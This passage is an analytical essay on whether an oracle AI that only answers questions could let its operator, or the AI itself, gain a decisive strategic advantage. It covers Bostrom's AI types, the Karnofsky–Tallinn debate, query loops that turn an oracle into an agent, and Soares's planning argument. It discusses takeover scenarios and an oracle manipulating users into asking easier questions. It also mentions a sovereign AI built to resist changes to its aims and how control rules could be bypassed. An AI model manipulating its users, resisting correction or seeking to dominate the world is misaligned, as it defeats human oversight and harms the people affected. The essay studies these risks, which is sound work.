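# Could an AI that only answers questions give anyone a decisive strategic advantage? Oracles, agents and the need for fast action

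## Oracles, agents, decisive advantage and closed loops

In writing on advanced artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. An agent is an AI that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, observing the results as it goes. People who worry about very capable AI have often proposed oracles as safer to build, since a machine that only answers questions cannot itself move money, troops or machinery. Whether an oracle would also give its owner less power is a separate question. An oracle far cleverer than any person might enable whoever questions it to dominate the world, or might come to dominate the world itself through the people who follow its advice. Or it might do neither, because dominating the world takes quick reactions and the people who have to act on its answers are slow.

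Suppose a government wants to buy up most of the world's supply of a metal that chipmakers need. On Monday evening an official describes the market to an oracle and asks which mines to approach, in what order and at what price. The oracle gives an excellent answer. The official reads it on Tuesday morning and gets a minister's signature after lunch, and the buyers start telephoning on Wednesday. By then a rival has signed with the second mine on the list and the price has risen by a tenth. The official can ask again and get another excellent answer, but it will also be a day and a half old when anyone acts on it. The government will still get its metal if the market settles down between rounds, but probably not if a competitor's agent is reading prices and signing contracts by the minute.

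### Four types of system

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted very capable AIs into four types. An oracle answers questions, in anything from full text to a single bit for yes or no. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range aims. A tool is a system its makers did not design to show goal-directed behaviour.

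Weak versions of these are familiar. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle for arithmetic, though he mostly uses "oracle" alone to mean a system far above human level in every domain. A reader commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book, suggested industrial robots as present-day genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as present-day sovereigns. However, a car that takes a destination, drives there and parks looks more like a genie. Bostrom says an owner could turn each type into the others, so he distinguishes them by the safety precautions that suit each one.

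The idea of a tool AI has a different origin. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that the institute, a research charity preparing for dangerous artificial agents, had neglected how ordinary software works. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, follow the route or ignore it.

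He summarised the contrast between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A maximises some parameter P, given an existing data set D.

A* = the action A with the highest P, given D

The tool then displays A*, its probable intermediate outcomes, and some other high-scoring actions, while the agent executes A*. Both can use the same calculation, so Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always leave out the execution step.

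A tool takes its data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, it can recommend collecting some, but it doesn't collect any itself, beyond perhaps a few simple lookups that its programmers have approved. The action it displays is therefore the best one for the world as recorded in D. How good that action still is when somebody takes it depends on what has happened since.

Karnofsky insisted that a tool was not an oracle. The oracles he had read about had a utility function, a built-in measure of how good each outcome is, which the system tries to maximise. Their designers hoped either to constrain them or to make them want to answer helpfully. A tool, he said, had no wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disagreed, and in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* he classed tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". If a system's output alone determines whether it is an oracle,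 Yudkowsky is right, and a tool AI is an oracle that wants nothing. Bostrom uses "tool" more loosely than Karnofsky. One of Bostrom's examples is a flight control system, which adjusts the aircraft without displaying anything for approval.

### What "without agency" can mean

Someone who says an AI has no agency may mean that it has no means of acting, so it only produces words and someone else has to act on them. To isolate this meaning, a participant in the forum thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* supposed that both kinds of system sit idle until a person speaks. The person can tell the agent "Take me to my house" and it will carry out its plan, but can only ask the tool for the quickest route.

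Or they may mean that the system has no preferences about the state of the world. A system that can only answer questions could still have such preferences. Bostrom considers an oracle whose goal is to be as accurate as possible over all the questions anyone will ever ask it. It would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easier questions, and it could do so through its answers alone. His remedy was to give it the goal of answering a single question and then shutting down. A flight control system is the reverse case, since it acts all the time but nobody thinks it has preferences about the world.

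A weaker meaning is that the system takes no action unless asked. A genie fits this meaning, even if what it does on command is drastic. Grace makes a related distinction between goal-directedness, the extent to which an AI acts on a set of preferences, and oversight, the extent to which people have a continuing say in what it does. She imagines an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and turns them into readable books, unprompted, without trying to achieve any outcome.

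| | Can act on the world directly | Has goals about the world | Acts unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | No | Possibly | No |
| Tool AI, in Karnofsky's sense | No | No | No |
| Genie | Yes | Possibly, at least while a command lasts | No |
| Sovereign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An argument about one column does not carry over to the next. An oracle's inability to move objects doesn't show that it has no goals, and a machine without goals can still give its owner a plan for winning a war.

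### Who would win

The operator of an oracle is the person, firm or state that puts questions to it and may act on the answers. Bostrom warns that even an oracle working exactly as its makers intended would give its operator immense power, which the operator might use illegitimately. An operator could become dominant this way even if the AI had no goals, but would need good answers and people able to act on them.

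It is harder for the AI itself to gain a decisive advantage than for its operator to, because the AI must have goals and reach them through people who carry out its suggestions without seeing where they lead. Evidence that operators can follow complicated instructions directly supports the operator's case but only partly supports the AI's, because competent people may also notice that something is wrong. The operator and the AI could also both lose. Bostrom describes a user who asks for a plan, follows it, and gets a result that satisfies the request in a form nobody wanted, just as if the AI had carried out the plan itself.

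"The operator" may be a small part of a large enterprise. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, and the United States government decided what to do with the result. But members of a winning group may turn on one another, a problem a single AI would not have. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred in which sixty members can seize power and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. Each of the original hundred therefore has some reason to leave the existing rules alone, since anyone could be shut out later.

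A powerful AI also does not automatically produce a winner. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, notes that the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone an advantage, if different owners ran them for different ends. For example, if anyone could rent an oracle, the customers who used it best would benefit more than the others, but every rival government could ask it the same questions.

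### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder achieve complete world domination. A country with the most wealth or the best army does not have one if everyone else, acting together, could still resist it.

Bostrom's example is the American nuclear monopoly. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union developed its own in 1949. Bostrom suggests that in between, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened, or carried out, a first strike on the industrial capacity of any country that tried to develop the bomb. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated something of this kind. The United States could also have traded its monopoly for a strong international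 government with sole control of nuclear weapons. The Baruch plan of 1946 proposed a version of that trade. An international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other side could easily outvote him.

It is doubtful that the monopoly amounted to a decisive advantage. One commenter in Grace's reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost a large part of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. A handful of bombs, which had to be flown through strong air defences, might not have defeated it. This objection is stronger for 1945 than for 1948, since Bostrom's scenario includes a build-up first.

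An actor with such an advantage might also choose not to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a retelling of Bostrom's chapter, stresses that a first strike would kill an incalculable number of people, cost a huge amount of money and perhaps make the public at home hostile. Bostrom expects these concerns to restrain actors less as the means improve. A state would be much more tempted to disarm every other state if it could do so at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, than if it had to fight a nuclear war.

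Technological leads are common but rarely give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom compares six technologies over which the superpowers raced, and the gap between the leader and the next to arrive ranged from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about sixty, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union launched a satellite about four months before the United States did, but this did not make it dominant. In a guest passage in Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this is normal for technology because ideas spread, the leader usually does better by selling its invention than by hoarding it, and a small group with a head start still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined.

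Christiano also estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter replied that the team would not have to outproduce the world if it could control a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Both estimates are rough, but they give some idea of how far ahead a team would have to be before no one could stop it.

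An ordinary lead can become a decisive one if progress speeds up. In Bostrom's worked example, an AI project takes nine months to get from human level to what he calls the crossover, the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does. It then takes three more months to reach a strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, it finishes in month twelve, while the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. The leader is still six months ahead, but its lead in capability has become enormous. It then has a few months to act, whereas American officials in 1945 had about four years, so it might lose its advantage through a delay that would have made no difference to them.

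### Open loops, closed loops and cycle time

A thermostat runs a closed loop. It measures the room's temperature, switches the heating on if the room is colder than the set temperature and off if it is warmer, and then measures again. A timer that runs the heating from six to eight every morning is an open loop, because it follows a plan fixed in advance and doesn't adjust to what happens. On an average day, both keep the room at about the same temperature. If somebody leaves a window open, the thermostat keeps the heating on for longer, even though it has no information about windows, while the timer still switches off at eight. The timer could do as well only if whoever set it had foreseen the open window.

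Karnofsky relied on the same idea when he wrote that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He was criticizing the plan to release an all-powerful agent based on an untested theory. His remark applies at least as well to an oracle's operator who plans to ask once and then follow a long list of instructions to the end.

But an oracle can form part of a closed loop. The operator acts, looks at what happened, describes it and asks again. The oracle supplies the decision and people supply the rest. The time that one turn of the loop takes is its cycle time:

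cycle time = query time + reading time + acting time

Query time covers describing the latest situation to the oracle and waiting for the answer. Reading time is how long someone then takes to understand the answer and agree to it. Acting time runs from that agreement until the action takes effect. Suppose these take two minutes, one hour and five hours. The whole cycle takes 362 minutes, so eliminating query time would shorten it by only about half of one per cent. Letting the AI place the orders itself would remove the hour of reading and perhaps much of the five hours of acting.

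The loop works only if each cycle finishes before the situation changes enough to make the last answer wrong. A thermostat that checks every few minutes is quick enough, because a room may drift by only a tenth of a degree a minute, which nobody minds. A cycle of a day or a week may be quick enough for an operator building factories or negotiating a treaty. But it is far too slow to exploit a share price that offers a profit for a few microseconds, one of the examples Gwern uses in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to argue that agents will displace tools.

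A closed loop that responds too slowly can be worse than no loop. Suppose the thermostat's readings go by courier to an oracle in another city, and the instruction comes back twelve hours later. The heating then comes on in the afternoon because the night was cold, and goes off at night because the afternoon was warm. The timer would have kept the room more comfortable, even though every instruction from the oracle was correct for the reading it was based on.

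Speed also depends on how much of the work has to pass through a person. In *Superintelligence 15* Grace observes that an AI probably loses little by checking in with its overseer once a day if it does a vast number of tasks in between. But if the overseer has to understand every decision about how the AI allocates its internal resources, the work could become very slow. An oracle's operator doesn't need to follow the reasoning behind an answer, so the AI can think as fast as its hardware allows. The delay comes from whatever has to happen in the world between one answer and the next question.

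### An oracle as an agent with a narrow channel

Once an oracle is part of a loop, it becomes harder to distinguish from an agent. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues remark that an oracle interacting with a persistent world is an agent whose actions consist of text, with less control and less action bandwidth. A persistent world carries on between questions, so if somebody acts on Monday's answer, Tuesday's question describes a world that the answer has changed. The oracle has less control because people may misread the answer, improve on it or refuse to follow it. It has less bandwidth because people can read and act on only so many answers a day. On this view, the oracle's disadvantage is a matter of degree, and cycle time is a fair measure of part of it.

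We can conclude less about goals from the remark. All the purpose in such a loop may belong to the operator, just as a thermostat's purpose belongs to whoever set the dial. But Genewein and colleagues think an oracle could acquire some purpose of its own. An oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error has an incentive to make the future easier to predict, and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. They also mention a proposal to avoid this, at least to some degree, by building "myopic" systems that optimise only for immediate results. So an oracle may count as an agent because of the loop it belongs to and still have no goal of changing the world, depending on how its makers trained it.

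In late 2026, people routinely use the leading models as agents. Genewein and colleagues list, among this year's results, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. An oracle is now one of these models that a developer, regulator or operator has chosen to restrict to answering questions, leaving a person to act on the answers.

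## The case that an oracle is enough

Writers have given two reasons why restricting a model to answering questions might not stop its owner from dominating the world. The first is that people could win by carrying out the answers themselves. The second is that somebody could easily turn the oracle into an agent, which could then win. If either is right, a rule that labs may build only oracles protects people less than it seems to. But only the first reason supports the claim that an oracle is enough, because the second still requires an agent for the takeover.

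### Two lines of code

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about both claims in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, first by phone and then over six weeks of email. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype, thought well of the Singularity Institute's work, and Karnofsky wanted to know why. On the phone, Karnofsky said that if a computer could calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its makers could have it report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn worried about the calculation itself, because a powerful enough system might, for example, turn the whole planet into computing hardware to check its answer.

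In an email reply, Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Once people had worked out how to make a machine do arithmetic, it far surpassed them almost overnight, without rewriting its own code. If someone understood equally well how to get from data to predictions, a computer could become far better than people at predicting just as suddenly, while still only doing a calculation.

Tallinn hadn't considered this possibility, and the next day he suggested three possible outcomes. If the oracle couldn't predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware, he doubted it would be more powerful than its makers. If it could predict them and made the changes, it would improve itself repeatedly, which was the outcome the institute feared. Or it might be able to improve itself but not do so. Tallinn thought this third state was unstable because someone could attach a trivial "master"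 program to the oracle, such as one that repeatedly asked it which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky couldn't see why an oracle would need any special mechanism to hold it back. He was picturing a program of two lines:

```
$prediction = prediction_function ($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The user proposes an action, and the program predicts what would happen and prints the result, but does not act on it. Karnofsky nevertheless called such a system "enormously dangerous", because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He was more worried about a person using it to gain control of the world than about anyone attaching it to a program with a mad goal. Tallinn agreed that someone could take over the world with an oracle that never improved itself, though he thought a bug or an ambiguous question might lead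 that person to destroy the world by accident.

Karnofsky and Tallinn still disagreed about how likely all this was. Tallinn ended by describing Karnofsky as at least 99 per cent confident that the first general AI would be an oracle without harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build some other kind. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but was perhaps close enough. Tallinn's own figure was below 10 per cent, and probably below 1. These numbers are about what people would build and how they would use it, and neither man estimated how likely an oracle's owner would be to win.

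The two-line program leaves its user to think up the actions. In a longer version by Karnofsky, the computer itself goes through a list of possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best, like the tool he described in public a year later. This loop runs entirely inside the computer, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone. If each prediction took a thousandth of a second, the program could compare a million proposals in about seventeen minutes. But it couldn't check every possible plan. With a hundred options at each of ten steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and checking them all at that rate would take about three billion years. Bostrom says of planning problems in general that more computing power can't make up for a poor method of search. A useful oracle would therefore need a good way of choosing which plans to examine.

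### What a head start is worth

Later that May, Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether, if several groups each had such an oracle, they would be under enormous pressure to cut the time it spent idle, for instance while it waited for a person. Karnofsky said yes, but he didn't think it mattered much. He thought that whoever switched one on a day before anyone else would have a decisive advantage, because they could use it to develop "superweapons" quickly and gain control of the world, including anyone still trying to build a rival system. The first reckless and unethical person to do so would probably win. In a later email he assumed a lead of at least a week, which he thought was plenty.

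The oracle would only design these weapons, and somebody else would have to build them. Karnofsky's conclusion depends on the building being quick, which he assumed without discussion. If a weapon takes a year to build and a rival gets an equally good oracle a week after the leader, the rival finishes its own weapon a week after the leader does. A week could still be enough if the leader were ready to use the weapon at once, or if the plan began with something quick that held the rival back. Tallinn had also mentioned pressure to sabotage competing systems, and Karnofsky agreed with that part most strongly. But being first with a weapon doesn't guarantee winning, since the United States had about four years alone with the atomic bomb and didn't take over the world.

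If a day's lead is decisive, taking a day to read an oracle's answers may forfeit the advantage. An operator who starts one day ahead, but takes two days longer than a rival's agent to approve and carry out each answer, soon loses that lead. Karnofsky avoided this problem because he thought it very unlikely that several reckless people would have such systems at once. His case is therefore strongest when the leading operator has no close rival.

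He did allow for the operator's slowness in another way. He suggested that a greedy owner might have the program alter its prediction method, calculate the action that takes over the world, and repeat until that action was "fast enough and high-confidence enough" to display. Here the owner makes speed a requirement of the plan. An oracle could similarly assume that its operator needs a day to do anything, and leave out every plan that depends on a quicker reaction. The operator would miss some plans that an agent could carry out, but that would not matter if one of the slow plans wins.

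However, such a plan still has to work against other people, and Karnofsky doubted that any intelligence could predict them precisely. He pointed out that people are much smarter than insects but still can't say exactly what a given insect will do. The more a plan depends on how rivals respond, the more often the operator will have to ask another question, and each one adds another day.

Tallinn also objected that if a system is brilliant in some fields and poor in others, rivals could attack its owners in the fields where it is poor. For example, the owner of an oracle that designs superb weapons but is poor at politics might end up well armed but facing a coalition of everyone else. Karnofsky answered that he had a general system in mind, so the objection applies mainly to specialised oracles.

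### The operator's intentions

Bostrom shares Karnofsky's worry about the person asking the questions, and adds that it matters which questions people may ask, in what order, and who sees the answers. An oracle that answers every question would help a bad owner as much as a good one, so its makers might build it to refuse any question if it predicts that answering would lead to catastrophe. With a sovereign they could go further, and design it to give no person or group special influence over the outcome and to resist anyone who later tried to change its aims. This is one reason Bostrom doesn't simply rank oracles as the safest type.

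Clay Farris Naff, a science writer commenting on *Superintelligence 15*, considered what sort of man was likely to end up in charge, and named Henry VIII, Stalin and Kim Jong-un. He argued that such characters are far from rare but that institutions usually constrain them, and he wanted a machine with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command. When people carry out an oracle's answers, some of them may refuse such a command themselves. A plan that needs ten thousand people can fail because a few hundred object or talk to a newspaper. An operator who replaces those people with software gains speed and removes that check.

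Tallinn warned that the operator may also come to harm. Karnofsky's remedy was for the user to check the predicted results before acting. The user could then add a constraint and ask again, as a driver can tell Google Maps to take a certain road. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace describes a difficulty with genies' previews that also applies to an oracle's plans. A preview can't describe the whole future, so the system has to select what to include. If it can't predict what the user would object to, it may leave out exactly that. Previews will therefore catch problems the system can already identify, such as a plan that costs too much, more reliably than its mistakes about what the user values.

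### One type doing another's work

Bostrom argues that each type of AI can do the work of the others. A genie becomes an oracle if its owner only ever commands it to answer questions. An oracle can replace a genie, because its owner can ask for the easiest way to get a command carried out. The answer might be step-by-step instructions or the source code for a genie. These two answers support different claims, because instructions leave people to do the work, while source code gives the owner an agent.

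Bostrom concludes that the types of AI don't differ in the capabilities they would ultimately provide, and he expects the differences in convenience and speed to be "relatively small". He compares them from the point of view of a designer who wants the safest system and can accept some delay, which somebody in a race may not be able to do. In her notes on the chapter, Grace takes Bostrom to mean that the types have mostly the same capabilities in the long run, and asks how well genies would prosper in a world with many sovereigns. An oracle may eventually give its owner everything a rival's agent could, but the owner may still lose because the rival got there first.

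Bostrom nearly makes this point when he notes that a superintelligent genie might predict its owner's next command, and asks what anyone gains by making it wait. One gain is that the owner may decide not to give the command. But waiting takes time, and a rival can choose not to make its own genie wait.

### The query loop

Turning an oracle into an agent doesn't require the oracle to write any code. In a forum comment, Ediz Ucar sketched a simpler method. Someone connects a program to things that can act in the world. The program asks a perfect oracle for the best action towards some goal, does what the answer says, takes account of the result and asks again. Tallinn's master program works the same way. Here is such a query loop for keeping a warehouse stocked:

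```
goal   = "Keep 400 crates in stock as cheaply as possible."
record = "Monday, 9:00. 350 crates in stock. Prices: ..."

repeat:
    question = goal + record + "What is the best next action?"
    answer   = ask_oracle(question)
    if answer is "nothing more to do": stop
    result   = carry_out(answer)
    record   = record + answer + result
```

On the first turn, the oracle answers that the program should order fifty crates from the cheapest supplier. The program places the order, and the supplier replies that it has only thirty. The program adds this reply to the record and queries the oracle again. The new question includes the thirty crates on the way, so the oracle answers that the program should buy twenty somewhere else. The oracle has only answered two questions, and it doesn't need to remember the first because the record contains it. The program has no rule for what to do when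 a supplier runs short, but it can respond to the shortage by following the oracle's new answer.

Commercial agents already work much like this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the program behind OpenAI's software-writing agent. The program sends text to a language model, which returns either a final reply or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests an action, the program carries it out, adds the output to the text and sends the text back. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of these actions. The text includes the history so far, so the model doesn't have to remember the previous exchange. If the history grows too long, the program replaces it with a shorter version. Someone who saw only the model's text output could easily take the model for an oracle.

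Suppose an oracle takes 2 seconds to answer a question. If a program acts on each answer at once, a cycle of question, answer and action takes about 2 seconds. If a person takes 5 minutes to read each answer and act on it, a cycle takes 302 seconds, about 150 times as long. In an eight-hour day, the program completes about 14,400 cycles and the person about 95. A faster oracle would speed up the program's cycle almost in proportion, but would hardly speed up the person's.

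Hiring more people solves part of the problem. About 150 people working on separate questions could act on as many answers a day as the program does. They could run 150 negotiations at once, but each person would still take five minutes to react, which is too slow for a negotiation that moves quickly.

These figures also depend on the result of each action being visible immediately. Often it isn't, and then both the program and the person have to wait.

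| Wait for each result | One turn with a program | One turn with a person | How many times longer the person takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 seconds | 302 seconds | 151 |
| 1 minute | 62 seconds | 362 seconds | 5.8 |
| 1 hour | 3,602 seconds | 3,902 seconds | 1.08 |
| 1 day | 86,402 seconds | 86,702 seconds | 1.003 |

The query loop therefore gives a huge advantage to someone trading shares but almost none to someone who has to wait overnight for an alloy test. Building Karnofsky's superweapons would probably involve a lot of that kind of waiting. In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky also questioned how much a loop that only sent data could do, since it might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. He thought a clever enough system would probably find a way round this.

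### When the best plan is an agent

The oracle might itself recommend being turned into an agent, as Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents*. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, using only the resources its owner has, such as money, energy and social power. The best plan uses those resources most effectively, and one of them is the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone the owner could hire. So for almost any goal, Armstrong argues, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the AI is, the better this plan becomes. The tool only has to rank plans by how well they would work. Despite the title, it doesn't have to want anything.

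This might not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that copies its software into an agent. It could also be designed so that people consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong calls an indirect way of making it an agent. These people would be carrying out answers by hand, as Karnofsky imagined, but they would also be doing the job of the program in a query loop. They would be slower than the program and, unlike it, able to stop, at least until following the advice became a habit.

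If Armstrong is right, having people carry out the AI's answers is usually not the best plan. It may still be good enough to win, and an owner who wants to keep people in charge can ask for the best plan that keeps the AI an oracle. But that owner gives up an advantage that a less careful rival will use.

In the comments under *Tools want to become agents*, one reader objected that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would do only that. The reply was that the tool could stop as instructed after suggesting a plan that would turn it into an agent. This seems right for a tool that can consider any kind of action, but Google Maps can only suggest routes. Another commenter expected future tools to develop out of earlier ones that hadn't turned themselves into agents. A defender of Armstrong's argument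 granted that it held clearly only in a toy example, and that the main question was how far it applied to real systems.

People may make a tool more of an agent even if nobody recommends it. A third commenter asked how anyone would stop them when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". But in 2011 Karnofsky had told Tallinn that attaching a car to Google Maps was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person, and that people didn't connect software to something that acts until they were very confident it was safe. Codex and similar products suggest that the temptation is stronger than he thought, although Codex does receive instructions about when to ask its user's permission. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that labs are trying to build agents because their users want them.

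Karnofsky later changed his mind about how easy tools would be to build. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in tools, but if he is right about agents, an operator who insists on an oracle may have to wait longer to get one and then still spend time reading its answers.

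### Whose advantage it is

If an operator wins by running a program that repeatedly queries an oracle and acts on its answers, the operator has won with an agent, because the oracle and the program together do everything an agent does. Ucar's sketch, Tallinn's master program and most of Armstrong's argument therefore support the claim that someone can turn an oracle into an agent, but they don't show that answers alone are enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Karnofsky claims that answers are enough for a single operator with a head start, and Tallinn accepted that this was possible. Bostrom makes both claims, but he gives little weight to the time people would take to act on the answers.

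We can test whether an advantage comes from the query loop or from the oracle's answers by replacing the program that runs the loop with a person and seeing whether the operator still wins. A government trying to buy up a metal while prices change every minute might succeed with the program and fail with an official, in which case its advantage would come from the loop. If the government is instead building something that takes a year, and tests each part overnight, it would finish at nearly the same time either way. Its advantage would then come from the quality of the answers, and an oracle would be enough.

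The distinction between oracles and agents matters less to someone deciding whether to let a company or a foreign government have an oracle. The owner could add the loop that makes it an agent in an afternoon, so allowing the oracle is close to allowing an agent. A rule that allowed oracles but banned agents would have to cover what owners connect to their oracles as well as what the oracles can do. If the rule held, the owner in the example would be back to about 95 turns in a working day, and could win only with a plan that needed no more than that.

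## The case that plans cannot be written far enough in advance

An operator who carries out an oracle's answers by hand gets perhaps 95 turns in a working day. The most cautious operator might want only one turn, to ask for a complete plan for gaining a decisive strategic advantage, then switch the oracle off and follow the plan to the end. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) argues that nobody could write down such a plan, however clever the oracle. He makes the argument in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post about why plans for hard goals tend to be dangerous.

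### Soares's four outputs

In Soares's example, a scientist asks an oracle for a whole programme of biological experiments. The oracle can easily name the first experiment, but the best second experiment depends on how the first one turns out. The plan therefore needs a separate instruction for each possible result, and then for each result that could follow. Soares thinks the oracle would run out of time even if it had unlimited memory. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the theory behind the experiments, and an oracle writing a complete plan would have to do this for every possible surprise, including those that would imply a different physics.

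A scientist in a laboratory has much less to do, because she only has to think about the results she actually gets. Soares therefore calls reasoners a way of compressing plans. The instruction "Do some science and think about what you find" is very short, but it covers every branch as long as whoever receives it can think.

He concludes that an oracle asked for a world-changing plan can return only one of four things:

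1. No plan found.
2. Memory and time exhausted.
3. A plan that involves running a real-time reasoner, meaning a system that must think afresh about new observations while events are under way.
4. A request for observations in real time, with the oracle choosing only the next act each time, usually for reasons people can't follow.

Soares, writing about safety, says an oracle that fails to produce a plan is about as useful as a rock. If the plan involves running a real-time reasoner, people have to make that reasoner safe, and if the oracle chooses every action, they have to make the oracle safe, so calling the system an "oracle" only gives them false comfort.

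Even if Soares is right about everything, his argument only rules out winning with a single long answer from an oracle. An operator could still win by repeatedly giving the oracle new observations and asking for the next action, if each round is quick enough. If the operator instead deploys a system that reasons in real time, any win would come from using an agent.

He also doubted that an oracle could design the reasoner itself, because specifying a working mind is hard. He expected people to get their first good reasoner from a more active system that had learned by working through many environments. Operators today can skip this difficulty, since an oracle's plan could include using a commercial agent.

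Soares thought some hard tasks might not have this problem. For example, a huge amount of fast trial and error might cure cancer. But he knew of no "pivotal act" (his circle's term for an action that changes humanity's strategic position) that looked easy enough to plan without real-time thinking.

### How quickly a plan grows

If each step of a plan can lead to any of b different observations, and the plan has d steps, the number of branches is

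b × b × ... × b (d times) = b^d

Suppose a laboratory runs one experiment a week for a year, and each has five distinguishable results. A complete plan has 5^52 branches, or about 2 × 10³⁶. A scientist who reads the results as they arrive has to think about only 52 results. More computing power hardly helps the oracle, because each extra week of planning takes five times as much memory.

However, b^d counts histories, and the same action can be right after many different histories. Suppose a warehouse holds between 0 and 400 crates and its manager places an order every week. There are about 10¹³⁵ possible histories of stock levels over a year. But if the right order depends only on the week and the current number of crates, the whole plan fits in a table of 401 × 52, or 20,852, entries. An oracle could write that table in advance, and a clerk could follow it.

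Soares's argument is therefore strongest when choosing the next step takes more than a short summary of the past. It often does in scientific research, because one result can change which questions are worth asking. Chess is hard to plan in advance for a different reason. The position on the board contains almost everything a player needs to know about the game so far, but there are more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions.

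### A chess book for a beginner

Soares said that an oracle couldn't tell you all your moves at the start of a chess game. In the replies, several people discussed whether an oracle could at least write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then world champion. The book would only need to cover the moves Carlsen was likely to play.

One commenter searched a database of games for an opening in which Black's replies were as predictable as possible. He found one and multiplied the probabilities of the six expected replies:

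0.73 × 0.72 × 0.83 × 1.00 × 0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 0.20

The first two figures come from Carlsen's own games and the rest from all players' games. After six moves, the beginner would still be in the prepared line about one time in five, and the position would then perhaps slightly favour Carlsen. Even if every reply were 98 per cent predictable, a forty-move line would hold up only about 45 per cent of the time (0.98^40).

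The commenter generously assumed that the beginner could memorise 1,000 moves, enough for 25 lines of forty moves. But those lines would have to be both predictable and winning, and he thought there could be enough of them only if every grandmaster and chess program had misjudged well-known positions. Carlsen could also ruin the preparation by deliberately choosing a reply that he normally plays one time in a hundred.

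One of the six figures is 100 per cent because White has just attacked a bishop, and Black always responds by using it to capture a knight. So the planner has some control over the number of branches and can prefer moves that leave the opponent only one sensible reply. An operator may be able to do the same outside chess. For example, a government that buys the only refinery for a metal doesn't need to predict which mines its rivals will approach.

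### Rules instead of branches

Another, better objection in the replies is that a plan doesn't have to list moves. Chess teachers give their pupils rules, such as capturing towards the centre and leaving the pawns around the king where they are, and each rule applies to an enormous number of positions. The commenter who offered these examples doubted that a list he wrote in a day would let a beginner beat even a modest club player. But he had no idea how good the best possible list would be. An oracle might invent a hundred new concepts as useful as "pressure" or "development" and explain them so well that players remembered them.

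His opponent replied that the reader was the limiting factor, because a beginner calculates slowly, overlooks captures and needs practice before any advice helps. The opponent dropped this objection after a commenter pointed him to research on "machine teaching", which studies how much faster a learner can improve with ideally chosen examples. He may have conceded too readily, since the commenter also said that the practical implications of the research were open to question.

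Soares agreed that a chess plan could plausibly be compressed without a full reasoner, that there were degrees of compression in between, and that his original comment had oversimplified. That adds a fifth possible output to his list, a plan made of rules that a person or a prewritten controller could apply. He still hadn't found a pivotal act that needed only "shallow realtime/reactive cognition", but he encouraged people to look for one.

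### What it is worth to adjust

A plan that ignores most branches may still do quite well. Computer scientists use the adaptivity gap to measure how much is lost by not adjusting along the way. It is the average result of the best policy that adjusts as it goes, divided by the average result of the best plan fixed in advance.

Brian Dean, Michel Goemans and Jan Vondrák introduced the measure in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (2008). One version of their problem is an official with ten days before a deadline and a list of jobs. The official knows what each job is worth and the odds of how long it will take, but learns the actual time only by doing it. A job unfinished at the deadline is worth nothing. Suppose there are three jobs:

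| Job | Value | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
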